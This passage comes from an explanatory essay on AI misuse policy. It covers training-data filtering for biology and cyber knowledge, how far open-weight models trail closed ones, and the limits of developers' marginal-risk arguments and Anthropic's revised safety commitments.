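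Removing worrying material from a model's training data may work better for biology than for cyber offence, because much of the worrying knowledge in biology is specialised. A model learns much about attacking software by learning to write it, so a developer can't remove all of that knowledge without making the model worse at programming. Even in biology, a model that reasons well may work out some of what its developer removed, and users can give it documents it wasn't trained on.

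The best open models are not far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The gap on cyber tasks appears to be longer. If the gap in biology is similar to the one on general benchmarks, a developer that spends three months perfecting its safeguards may finish just as an open model with similar abilities appears.

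### Whether a developer can point to its rivals

A developer can reply that strong safeguards on its own model achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument about the Amazon report. The company found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's earlier open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of these flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, Fable 5 added almost no risk, and the government had withdrawn it over help that anyone could get from other models.

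The reply is convincing for abilities that are already common. It is much weaker for the world's most capable model, because no other model offers the same help, so nearly all of the risk from its new abilities is added by that model. Once rivals have caught up a few months later, the developer can fairly say that its model adds less risk. A developer that wants to use this argument should therefore have to show that a less protected model, equally useful for the ability in question, is already available.

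Marginal risk can also be misleading when several developers rely on it. If only one poorly protected model has a dangerous ability, its developer can remove the danger by withdrawing the model. Once a rival releases a second such model, neither developer can remove the danger alone. The rival can truthfully say that its model gave attackers almost nothing new, but its release has made the danger much harder to remove, or impossible to remove if the model has open weights.

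Anthropic no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals do, and the main reason it gives is competition. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Critics can answer that any developer can call itself careful. Anthropic still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do, and it promises to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It will rarely have that confidence while open models trail by a few months and users can cheaply remove their safeguards.
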